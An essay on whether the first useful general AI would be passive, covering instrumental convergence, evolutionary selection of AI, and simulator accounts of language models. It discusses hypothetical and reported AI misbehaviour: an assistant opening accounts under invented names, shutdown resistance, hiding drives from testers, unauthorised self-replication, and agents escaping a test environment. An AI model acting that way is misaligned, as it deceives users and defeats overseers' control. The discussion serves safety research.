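# Would the First Useful General AI Be Passive? Arguments About Default AI Motivation

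## What it would mean for a general AI to be passive

The question of default AI motivation is what goals a general AI would have if its builders made no particular effort to shape them. A general AI is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones nobody specifically built it for. The question belongs partly to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, and partly to the philosophy of action.

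Two answers have received most of the attention. The first is that intelligence leads to good conduct. One version holds that any agent, simply by being an agent, must respect the freedom and well-being of all others. Armstrong argues against this view, which he calls surprisingly common, in *General purpose intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The second answer is that a general AI is dangerous by default. In an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that general AI is "not automatically nice" and "by default does things we regard as harmful". He thinks someone has to make the system "friendly", an older term meaning that an AI's goals are reliably good for people.

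A third possibility is that the first useful general systems would be passive, meaning they would do what someone asked and then stop. One participant in *No Basic AI Drives*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, comes close to this view. Nobody expects friendliness to arise in a machine without deliberate design, the participant argues, so why expect that of unlimited self-improvement, which is also complicated?

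The claim that general AI would be passive denies the first step of the usual argument for AI risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out that argument in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they choose actions because those actions lead to some outcome. Second, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Third, such systems would be able to take control of the future. Much of the dispute is over the second step, and over how hard it is to give a machine good goals.

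In his version of the argument that AI will seek power, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) treats as a leading formulation, the researcher Joe Carlsmith holds that aligned agents (roughly, ones with the goals people intended) will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. A passive system fits neither category, so the comparison doesn't cover it. If builders get passive systems by default, nobody has to work out how to give a system good goals before using it, and more of the danger comes from what people ask it to do.

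### Three properties under one name

"Passive" tends to cover three different properties, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others. A system that is passive in the strict sense acts only when asked, stays within the request and stops when it has finished. An unmotivated system has no goal of its own that persists across tasks or prompts. A weakly motivated system has goals but pursues them with little effort or gives up easily.

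Suppose training has left an AI assistant with a steady preference for one airline. The assistant has a browser and a payment card, and a user asks it to book a return trip from Leeds to Lisbon in the second week of May for under £400. It does nothing until it gets this request, then keeps to the dates and budget and picks its preferred airline from the flights that qualify. The next month it does the same for a trip to Oslo. This assistant is passive but still has a motivation, which a user could not detect from a single booking.

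Now suppose the assistant has no such leaning and the cheap seats have sold out. It opens accounts under invented names to collect new-customer discounts, and writes to other passengers offering to buy their tickets. It stops when it gets a ticket, and nothing carries over to the next request. The assistant has no lasting goal, but it tries hard and goes far outside what the user asked for.

Suppose an AI assistant has the standing goal of keeping its user's travel costs down. Without being prompted, it checks whether a fare has fallen, but it stops when it finds that its login has expired. The assistant isn't passive, since it started the check on its own, but giving up so easily shows that its motivation is weak.

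A system can also be weak because it uses a limited range of means, even if it works hard. Grace imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules ("if body is in hallway, move North"). It might work all day, but it would not search for new ways to tidy the house, and nothing in its rules would lead it to rebuild itself as a more single-minded tidier. She calls such machines weak pseudo-agents and contrasts them with utility maximisers, which always take the action that scores best on one consistent ranking of outcomes.

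Another classification sorts systems by their output. An oracle answers questions. Tool AI, a wider class, returns information or plans and leaves any action to people. An agent acts in an environment over many steps to reach a goal. Asked about a trip to Lisbon, an oracle would name the airlines that fly direct, a planning tool would return three priced itineraries, and an agent would buy the ticket. In 2012 there was a public dispute over whether AI builders would be content with tools.

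These categories are an imperfect guide to motivation. An oracle that favours one airline can slant its answers, and an agent that books the trip and then halts is passive. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use "passive" more loosely, as the opposite of agential. They treat agency as a profile on seven dimensions: representation of the surroundings, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust gathers ranks low on these dimensions but still has some agency. They also observe that present AI agents get their goals mostly from their human operators and are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. A system can therefore rank fairly high on most of the dimensions and still have no goal of its own.

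### Final goals and what follows from them

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means. For example, a traveller might want a ticket so she can get to Lisbon, and want to get to Lisbon so she can see her sister. Somewhere this chain ends in something she wants for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent's final goals as its *raison d'être*, to which it tailors everything else it does.

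*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this distinction to state two theses that most later writing on AI motivation either relies on or attacks. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, so getting better at the search does not determine the goal. A superintelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

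Armstrong points out that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a narrower form of it. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He sets such cases aside and claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal *can exist*.

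The orthogonality thesis undercuts the hope that intelligence guarantees good conduct. It gives much less support to the view that AI is dangerous by default, because it concerns only what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. The thesis also does not address passivity, because Bostrom pictures possible agents as points on a graph of intelligence against final goals, and a system with no final goal has no place on that graph.

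Arguments for danger rely more on the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The reasoning about survival is typical. An agent whose goal extends into the future can, in many scenarios, do more for that goal by still being around, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence.

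The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case four years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). He defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He argues that a goal-seeking system gains from improving itself, but first needs to be clear about its goals, because a careless change might lead its future versions to work against them. It then has reason to protect those goals from tampering, itself from destruction, and its supply of resources. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. By its own values, the robot should resist being turned off, because it would then play no more chess. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but thinks "drive" is an unhelpful word because it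 suggests an inner urge, whereas most people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without having a drive to do it.

Both arguments start from a system that already acts on a final goal. Omohundro's talk defines an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". The phrase "of any design" therefore covers neural networks, theorem provers and other systems only if they are already pursuing a goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), his later summary, states this condition in its opening words, "If your goal is to play good chess". If a system has no goal, the argument implies nothing about the off switch. Assuming a goal is not a flaw in the reasoning, but it means that convergence cannot show that a general AI will have goals.

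Even a system with goals will not necessarily do everything that would further them. Thorstad separates the claim that power would serve many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He writes that money would serve most of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The power-seeking theorems, a family of mathematical results, are meant to bridge the gap between power being useful and agents pursuing it, but Thorstad thinks they fail.

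Grace suggests that short-term goals may be fairly harmless, since a player who cares most about the current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources for better chess. But an article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee, and argues that even this gives it a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, since each recount slightly raises the probability that there are 32. It would do this only if it were a maximiser and recounting used up nothing it cared about. A weakly motivated system would count once and stop. Having no goal beyond the task therefore does not seem enough to prevent convergence, and a good deal seems to depend on how hard the system tries during the task.

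Some people deny that an intelligent system without goals is conceivable. One commenter in *No Basic AI Drives* says that an AI with no drives "would be a brick". A respectable definition of intelligence lends this view some support. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who defines intelligence as the computational part of "the ability to achieve goals in the world". But a system can have that ability and get its goals from somebody else, just as a locksmith can open doors he has no wish to open. Sutton, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour. By that test, the travel assistant does have a goal for the ten minutes it spends on the booking. It is an open question whether that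 description is still useful an hour later, or when the user asks for something else.

### From text predictor to agent

The leading general-purpose systems start out as language models, which developers turn in stages into systems that can do things like book a trip. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds text to a neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After a vast number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, geography, the names of airlines and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these improve its predictions. At this point it does little besides continue text. Given the words "I need to get to Lisbon in May", it may well continue with a paragraph of a travel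 blog.

To turn the model into an assistant, developers usually train it further on sample conversations with helpful replies, and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model produces several replies to a request, and human raters, a second model or an automatic check scores them. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward can also depend on the outcome of a whole task, such as whether a practice website shows a valid booking at the end.

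The last stage adds a scaffold, which is software around the model that calls it repeatedly and gives it memory and tools. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a search engine and a payment form. The model's output names a tool and what to enter in it. The scaffold carries out that step, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message or the loop reaches a limit on the number of steps.

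"The AI" can therefore mean the model alone or the model together with its scaffold, and the two can differ in motivation. A model that retains nothing between calls can be run by a scaffold with a notes file containing the instruction "keep travel costs low" and a timer that calls the model every night. The combined system then has a persisting goal and acts unprompted, though neither is true of the model alone. Conversely, a scaffold that runs only on request and stops after twenty steps limits how far the model can act on any tendency in its weights to pursue goals.

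This history also weakens the doubt raised in *No Basic AI Drives*, which assumes that complex behaviour requires "explicit, mathematically precise definitions" from a programmer. As Chai and Railton note, pretraining relies on fairly generic learning algorithms and large amounts of data rather than explicit rules. A network can acquire grammar without anyone specifying it, so the absence of a goal from the source code is poor evidence that the trained system has no goal.

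### What counts as first, and as useful

"Useful" has to exclude trivial cases. *No Basic AI Drives* describes a machine that is told to reach Africa and simply waits for continental drift to take it there. Another participant replies that nobody could tell this machine from a program that does nothing, which anyone can write. At the other extreme, if a system is useful only when it can run a company for a year without supervision, then every useful system is an agent by definition. A workable standard between these extremes is that a system is useful if people choose it, across many fields, for work they would otherwise give to a skilled person.

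AI might have superhuman ability in every field without any single system being general. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of services. *Book Review*, an account of it on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains that each service would far outdo any human at its own task, but the one that runs presidential campaigns could no more design a rocket than Photoshop could run a spreadsheet. It is harder to argue for passivity in a single system that can both run campaigns and design rockets.

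"First" is the most ambiguous of these words, since it could refer to the typical system of the earliest generation or to every system in it. A commenter in *No Basic AI Drives* insists on the stricter reading, because if one early general AI improves itself without limit and takes over, the 999 others that did not are "relatively uninteresting". That is a serious point about safety, but the typical system matters more for the question of default motivation, because a default is what the ordinary methods of the time produce when nobody is aiming at anything else.

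Counting all the designs that are possible in principle doesn't help either. Another commenter remarks that in some sense most possible bridges collapse, but that we can infer almost nothing from this about the bridges engineers build. Armstrong similarly expects the first AIs to come from a specific team using specific methods, which will probably focus on a small part of the space of possible goals. Whether a system ends up with a goal depends on the process that makes the system, and natural selection is the only process known to have made a general intelligence so far.

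## Whether drives come only from evolution

Natural selection gave people general intelligence together with hunger, fear, ambition and a strong wish to stay alive, so it is hard to tell from humans whether these drives come with intelligence or only from evolution. If they come only from evolution, engineers might be able to build intelligence without them.

Alexander Kruel made an early argument for this in the 2011 post that opened the LessWrong discussion of basic AI drives. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that intelligence helps with almost any goal. He then asks why a machine would use its full potential for intelligence and not just as much as someone told it to use. He imagines a human infant with no evolved drives, such as the urge to avoid pain, find food or gain status. Kruel thinks the child would have the same potential as any other but would never try to get rich or rule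 a country, because nothing would prompt it to.

His main argument is that unbounded self-improvement, like friendliness, is too complex to arise by accident. A machine would have to persist through countless problems that nobody had defined for it. To protect itself, it would also need some idea of what counts as its death, and it isn't obvious whether a program dies when it stops computing or moves to other hardware. He doesn't deny that someone could build all this on purpose, and he accepts that a full maximiser of expected utility might have the drives Omohundro describes. But he regards such a maximiser as a sophisticated design that nobody will build by accident.

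Friendliness and self-improvement are hard for different reasons, which weakens the comparison. Friendliness is hard mainly because human values are hard to specify. Self-improvement is hard to carry out, but a system that can plan may work out the steps itself. One participant points to chess programs, whose programmers supply the aim of checkmate and leave the program to find the moves. A capable planner could likewise arrive at self-improvement if it helped with the goal, but it would not arrive at human values, because they don't help it win at chess. Kruel's argument therefore counts against the idea that intelligence alone produces drives, but it is much weaker against Omohundro, who derives drives from a goal and the ability to plan for it.

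Another participant partly defends Kruel by observing that a goal alone does not make a program run. "Maximise this function" does nothing until somebody adds a method, such as trying a thousand random values and keeping the best. The method also strongly affects how passive the program is. A program that tries a thousand values will stop there even if the next one would have been far better, whereas one that searches until someone presses a key will not stop on its own.

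### The machine that waits for Africa

Kruel's machine that reaches Africa by continental drift is an example of a goal given without a method. The order to reach Africa includes no deadline, and a machine has no natural impatience to make it hurry. Some participants answered that such programs are irrelevant, because people write software for a purpose and speed is among the first things they ask for. Another thought that the patient machine would be far from idle. With an endless planning horizon and almost no discounting, meaning that it valued later results almost as much as earlier ones, it might first make sure that it and Africa both survived, for example by building a defence against meteorites, and travel afterwards.

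One participant put numbers on the choice. Suppose that being in Africa is worth 100 units to the machine, and that its chance of destruction is 0.00001% a year, or one in ten million. If it goes now, it gets 100 units. If it waits a year first, it can expect

100 × (1 − 0.0000001) = 99.99999 units.

Going now is better by 0.00001 units, so a machine that always takes the option with the highest expected value will go now. The participant concludes that any risk of death gives such a machine a reason to hurry.

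This reason is very weak, though. Suppose that going now means building a boat, while a free ferry leaves in a year. If building the boat costs the machine more than 0.00001 units of effort, it will wait for the ferry. (If it would have to build the same boat next year, waiting saves nothing and going now still wins.)

If continental drift took 50 million years, the machine would have less than a 1% chance of lasting that long, so waiting would be worth less than one unit. It would set off now unless the trip would lose it more than about 99 units. With these numbers, a maximiser would not normally behave like Kruel's patient machine. Kruel's example works only if the machine faces almost no danger or doesn't weigh its options in this way.

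The same reasoning applies to the meteorite defence. Ten years of construction would add about one chance in a million that the machine is destroyed before it leaves, so the defence is worth building if it improves the chance of arriving by more than that. A patient maximiser with no penalty for effort could justify some absurd precautions, much like the endless recounts of Bostrom's paperclip counter. Even a small penalty would rule most of them out.

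Patience therefore doesn't make a system passive. Intelligence alone doesn't determine how much weight a system gives to avoiding delay or effort. Natural selection played a large part in setting those weights in animals, while in machines they depend on the builders and their methods. Kruel notes that builders who want speed also tend to limit the time, space and resources a machine can use.

### What evolution selects and what training selects

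Drexler gives a more general reason to expect engineered systems to lack animal drives. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026), which he first published under another title in November 2025 and substantially revised two months later, contrasts a "creature frame", in which people expect a capable AI to have interests of its own, with a "resource frame", in which AI is a pool of abilities that people can shape and direct. His basic principle is that what a process selects determines what comes to exist.

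Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that dies without offspring passes on nothing, and every living thing comes from an unbroken chain of DNA copying that goes back billions of years. Drexler concludes that self-preservation in animals is a precondition for everything else. Animals have their mental abilities because those abilities, or traits that came with them, helped their ancestors survive and breed.

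In machine learning, training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a set of tasks. Researchers also select network designs that learn well, training procedures that work reliably, and data that lead to the behaviour they want. A system's own survival is not the target at any of these levels. The training program also uses a half-trained network's errors to improve it, while a dead animal contributes nothing further. Engineers can copy a good idea from one system into an unrelated one, whereas evolution cannot copy the wings of birds into bats.

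AI systems can therefore do without much of what organisms need. People can copy a system, update it from outside and leave it switched off for a year without harming it. In Drexler's example, the systems in a deployed fleet share what they learn, so the knowledge survives without any individual system needing a drive to preserve itself. He says current systems show "responsive agency", meaning they apply intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role, but have no autonomous goals.

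This is a good argument against one source of drives, but a weaker argument that trained systems will have none, because selection can also produce traits that nobody was selecting for. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeders who unintentionally produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again.

Drexler leaves room for such cases by distinguishing foundational from contingent agency. Foundational drives would be inherent in a capable system, as survival is in an animal. Contingent agency comes from particular conditions, such as reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of the goal-directed people in the training text, or a design that maintains a goal over time. He considers contingent agency easier to deal with, since builders can change the conditions that produce it.

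That seems right while the builders are still deciding how to train a system. But once a system has acquired a tendency, it may still be strong even if different training would have prevented it. Similarly, a child raised in another country would have learned a different native language, but hardly anyone could unlearn theirs at will.

Drexler also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. He says they must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in *every* sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that some designs avoid it, and he sketches one. But one good design can't show that drives don't emerge *by default*, which is a claim about the usual result. Many people who worry about AI also claim only that dangerous systems are likely, or that a single one might be enough to cause serious harm.

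Drexler compares the selection pressure that AI does face to the breeding of domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and company, and cattle for milk and docility, and many of these traits would be a handicap in the wild. AI systems are likewise selected for being useful and pleasing to people. He doesn't find this entirely comforting, because social media algorithms also did what their owners selected them to do, which was to hold people's attention, and he blames them for addiction and polarisation. An AI could do this kind of harm without having any drives.

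### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects natural selection to shape AI despite these differences. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, where Chrome took users from Internet Explorer until Microsoft built a new browser on Chrome's underlying technology. AI systems also meet the conditions, since companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones, and copy the ones that sell.

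Hendrycks then argues that selfish variants will tend to win. An agent told not to *get caught* breaking the law has options that a law-abiding agent lacks, so it will sometimes get better results. An AI that a company has built into its daily operations is harder to switch off, and so more likely to last. He expects this to happen quickly, because new versions of an AI can follow each other far faster than human generations.

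Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often in ways that harm others, whether or not the system intends anything. His examples include a charming AI that people become too attached to, and one that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless. He adds that selfishness in this sense need not involve seeking power or preserving oneself. A completely passive assistant could be selfish if its pleasant manner led people to install it everywhere. So even if Hendrycks is right about which systems will spread, he needs a further argument to show that they will have drives.

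Lewontin's conditions also leave open which traits will spread. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how traits evolve. If copies perfectly resemble their originals, it reduces to

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*,

where *z* is an individual's level of the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies and negative when they leave fewer.

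Suppose half of all AI assistants resist being switched off, and customers copy the compliant ones three times as often. The resisters will make up 25% of the next generation and 10% of the one after that. If the copying rates are reversed, they will make up 75% and then 90%. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, so we can't use those conditions to predict whether resistance will spread. That depends on who or what decides which systems get copied.

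### Whether AI is a domestic animal

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". He needs only Lewontin's conditions to show that selection applies to AI, and dog breeding also satisfies those. But his argument that selection produces selfish AI relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody is choosing. They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is not very Darwinian by this standard, because engineers often make large, deliberate changes and companies borrow from one another's products. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference from selection in the wild is that people with some foresight do the selecting.

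Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so many people regard their domestication as incomplete. By the same test, AI is thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and letting them compete. Selfishness towards people is usually a disadvantage under domestication. Owners often kill aggressive dogs, for example, or prevent them from breeding. But Boudry and Friederich say a domesticated system may still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal.

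Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he argues that competition often leaves the people in charge with little choice. If selecting against selfish traits makes a company's product less competitive, its rivals can sell a more selfish one. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite competition. Airlines have to persuade passengers that flying is safe, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. These are reasonable counterexamples to the idea that competition always erodes safety. However, a hidden tendency in an AI may be easier to miss than a plane crash. If an AI gets good results partly by ignoring its limits, a customer may see only the results. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge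 that AI is harder to regulate than an aeroplane because it is more opaque and has a much wider range of uses.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, have since argued against comparing AI with domesticated animals. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections to the comparison. One is that breeders chose traits, such as the taste of milk, that didn't affect whether people could control the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of it than the systems do.

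Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. This suggests that skill alone doesn't bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program, as Boudry and Friederich point out, has no information about what it is or how people trained it. It therefore could not resist its developers even if resisting would help it win. A general system could have that information, which makes the chess example much less reassuring.

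### What would make selection blind

Competition makes selection blind only if systems multiply without a person deciding which ones to copy, the copies differ in ways that they pass on, and their survival depends on something other than human approval. Something like this happens in Tierra, a closed digital environment where small programs replicate and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts that, over many generations, it has produced parasites, deception and arms races.

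Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving in this direction. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to produce new versions of its own coding agents. Boudry seems right to class this as breeding, since, as he points out, scores on coding tests largely determine which agents have descendants, and people chose the tests.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like an ecology than a farm, since so many people are altering and copying the models for different reasons. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that varied tastes make it less likely that one kind of AI will take over. He is right that selection by many people differs from selection by no one, but some of those people may want exactly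 the traits that others fear, such as skill at evading filters or attacking computers. Boudry calls this breeding by bad actors, which is a fair description, but it doesn't make the resulting AI less dangerous.

Selection would become truly blind if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. It accepts that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution, but says that it opens the way to evolution. Attempts to delete such systems could make matters worse by leaving the copies best at avoiding deletion, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer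 viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a true catastrophe.

Both sides want to keep self-replicating AI from escaping, but it is less clear where the controls should begin. A release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". That is probably impossible for models that people have already downloaded and can copy privately. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a reproducible way to decide when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. Some such measure seems necessary because many real cases will fall between "breeder" and "ecosystem".

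### Whether human choice rules drives out

Even when people control all the copying, their selection can miss a particular trait. A farmer who chooses cows by milk yield, for example, does not select for healthy hearts. Müller and colleagues similarly argue that as AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which limits how well tests can detect rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million tasks in ordinary use would lead to about ten disasters.

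In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that animal breeders also judged by appearances and for millennia knew nothing about genetics. They still produced docile dogs, so the method can work for observable traits. It gives much less assurance about traits that never appeared while breeders were watching, and the poisonous potatoes show that breeders could get something they had not chosen.

A hidden drive would spread only if it went along with something that people reward. That seems plausible, since a system that never gives up may finish more of its tasks, which developers will want. By choosing such systems, people could favour a tendency that nobody had asked for.

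A system that knew how its developers were testing it might also hide a drive deliberately, behaving well until they released it. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already need selfish motives to do this, so deception can't explain where the motives came from. They are right, and this counts against Hendrycks's evolutionary story. But deception could still protect a drive that had some other origin, and Boudry and Friederich say they have not ruled out catastrophes of that kind.

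Human choice during training therefore seems to make drives less likely but doesn't rule them out. It should work best against tendencies that are easy to notice and that nobody wants, such as open defiance. It is much less effective against tendencies that are rare, hard to see or useful for the task.

Boudry would still insist that people use the word "goal" for two different kinds of thing. Evolved creatures have drives that hold across situations and are tied to a sense of self, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. Unless someone asks them something, he writes, current systems will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". One reader answered with an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader called this functional self-preservation. That probably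 claims too much, because the agents were working on a task that people had set, and hiding from detection could have been a means to finish it. But a system that waits for instructions may go far beyond them once it has started, and it did not take generations of blind selection to produce one.

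## How training on prediction yields ability without a goal in the world

A language model picks up much of its general ability in pretraining, before anyone rewards it for finishing a task. At this stage, training favours only accurate prediction of text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a skin-cream review that breaks off after "the difference is night and". Suppose a half-trained model gives "day" a probability of 0.6 at this point and spreads the other 0.4 over the rest of its vocabulary. The training program looks up what the reviewer wrote next, finds "day", and computes the loss:

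loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next word)

Here the loss is 0.51. It would have been 4.61 if the model had given "day" a probability of 0.01, and zero if the model had been certain of it. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Given the same words again, the model might now give "day" a probability of 0.61.

The logarithm heavily penalizes false confidence. If the phrase ends in "day" nine times out of ten and in "dawn" the tenth time, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. Changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 raises the average to 0.47, because the loss is so large when the phrase ends in "dawn". Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, which may not reflect the truth. If people who review skin creams tend to exaggerate, a model that predicts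 their reviews well will exaggerate too.

Nothing the model does during this process can change the review. The program reads off the probability for "day", adjusts the weights, and then adds "day" to the text, whichever word the model rated most likely. Suppose some weights made the model favor words that would persuade people to buy the cream. Nobody reads the predictions, and the rest of the review is already on file, so this preference could not lower the loss. It would usually raise it, by taking probability away from the words that actually come next.

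Training on fixed text therefore doesn't reward a model for changing the world. This doesn't rule out a goal, since training wouldn't remove a tendency that didn't affect the predictions, but such a tendency would have to arise by accident. Kruel's point about complexity is stronger here than it was against Omohundro, because pretraining doesn't supply a goal from which the other drives could follow.

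### A simulator and its characters

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus developed this idea into a general account of language models in the essay *Simulators*. *Janus' Simulators*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the older categories that Janus argues do not fit a model like GPT. They include the agent, the oracle, and the genie, which carries out an order and then waits for the next one.

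On the simulator view, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) continues a document in whatever way the preceding text makes likely. The continuation may include people with plans, but the model can write them without sharing their goals, roughly as the laws of physics govern a chess player's movements without aiming to win the game. A base model can write a general's plan for an invasion, then a pacifist's speech against it, then a railway timetable. Each character's goals last only as long as the scene. If stories about smugglers usually end in an arrest, the model will probably write one even when the smuggler's scheme is clever.

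Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce prediction error, but it doesn't follow that the trained model has the goal of predicting text. A model that pursued that goal would have the usual instrumental reasons to improve itself and avoid being switched off. It would also have a reason to make text easier to predict, for instance by steering conversations towards predictable material such as multiplication tables. Pretraining doesn't reward any of this behavior.

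The philosophical paper *Transforming Agency* (2024) also denies that language models are autonomous agents, and calls them language automata. But it warns against the phrase "stochastic parrots", which suggests that they only recombine what they have read. Their abilities do seem to go further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some method for multiplying. People write about nearly everything, so predicting their writing takes similarly broad knowledge, and a model can have that knowledge without caring how anything turns out.

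A base model is therefore close to a general system with no motivation, but it is not obedient. Even a finished assistant may not follow a request if the usual chat formatting is removed. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the line "Please write me a poem about cats". Without the formatting, nothing marked the line as a request, so instead of writing a poem, the model continued the line as if it had come from a file, adding the closing brackets and settings of a programming notebook.

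### Whether the intelligent part can do without the acting part

Some people conclude that intelligence and agency are separate components. They argue that modern machine learning gets its power from finding patterns and compressing data, and that planning and acting are fairly simple routines wrapped around this. If they are right, builders could use a superhuman predictor without those routines. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting, relies on a similar separation.

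The main objection is that a system may need agency to become intelligent. Someone who wants to understand a subject has to choose what to read, which question to ask next and when to give up on an idea. Claude Shannon, who introduced information entropy in 1948, could not have found the concept by predicting existing textbooks. Chai and Railton similarly say that agency gave organisms advantages in learning and problem-solving, which were a key driver of the evolution of intelligence.

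This objection seems weaker for language models than for animals, because people have already done much of the exploring and written down the results. A toddler has to drop a cup to see what happens, but a model can learn this from thousands of descriptions. Models lose this advantage when the knowledge they need hasn't been written down. A system meant to invent new concepts may have to set itself sub-goals, try them and abandon the ones that fail. Its builders could try to remove the agency afterwards and keep the knowledge, but they would still have had to run the agent first. So the separation of ability from goals seems fairly safe to assume for work that draws on existing knowledge, but much more doubtful for original research.

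### Goals copied from people

People with goals wrote the training text, so a good predictor has to represent goals. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. In the continuation by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, David turns out to have wanted the same job for months, and he writes Linda a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know.

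In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls this route to goal-directed behaviour the "mimicry channel". Language models learn to model the thinking of people who value their own survival and seek power, and the right context can bring out these patterns. Drexler argues that builders can change such patterns more easily than evolved drives, but the patterns can still cause harm while they are active. A model that simulates a fraudster and has a real bank login can commit real fraud, even though the underlying model has no goal of its own.

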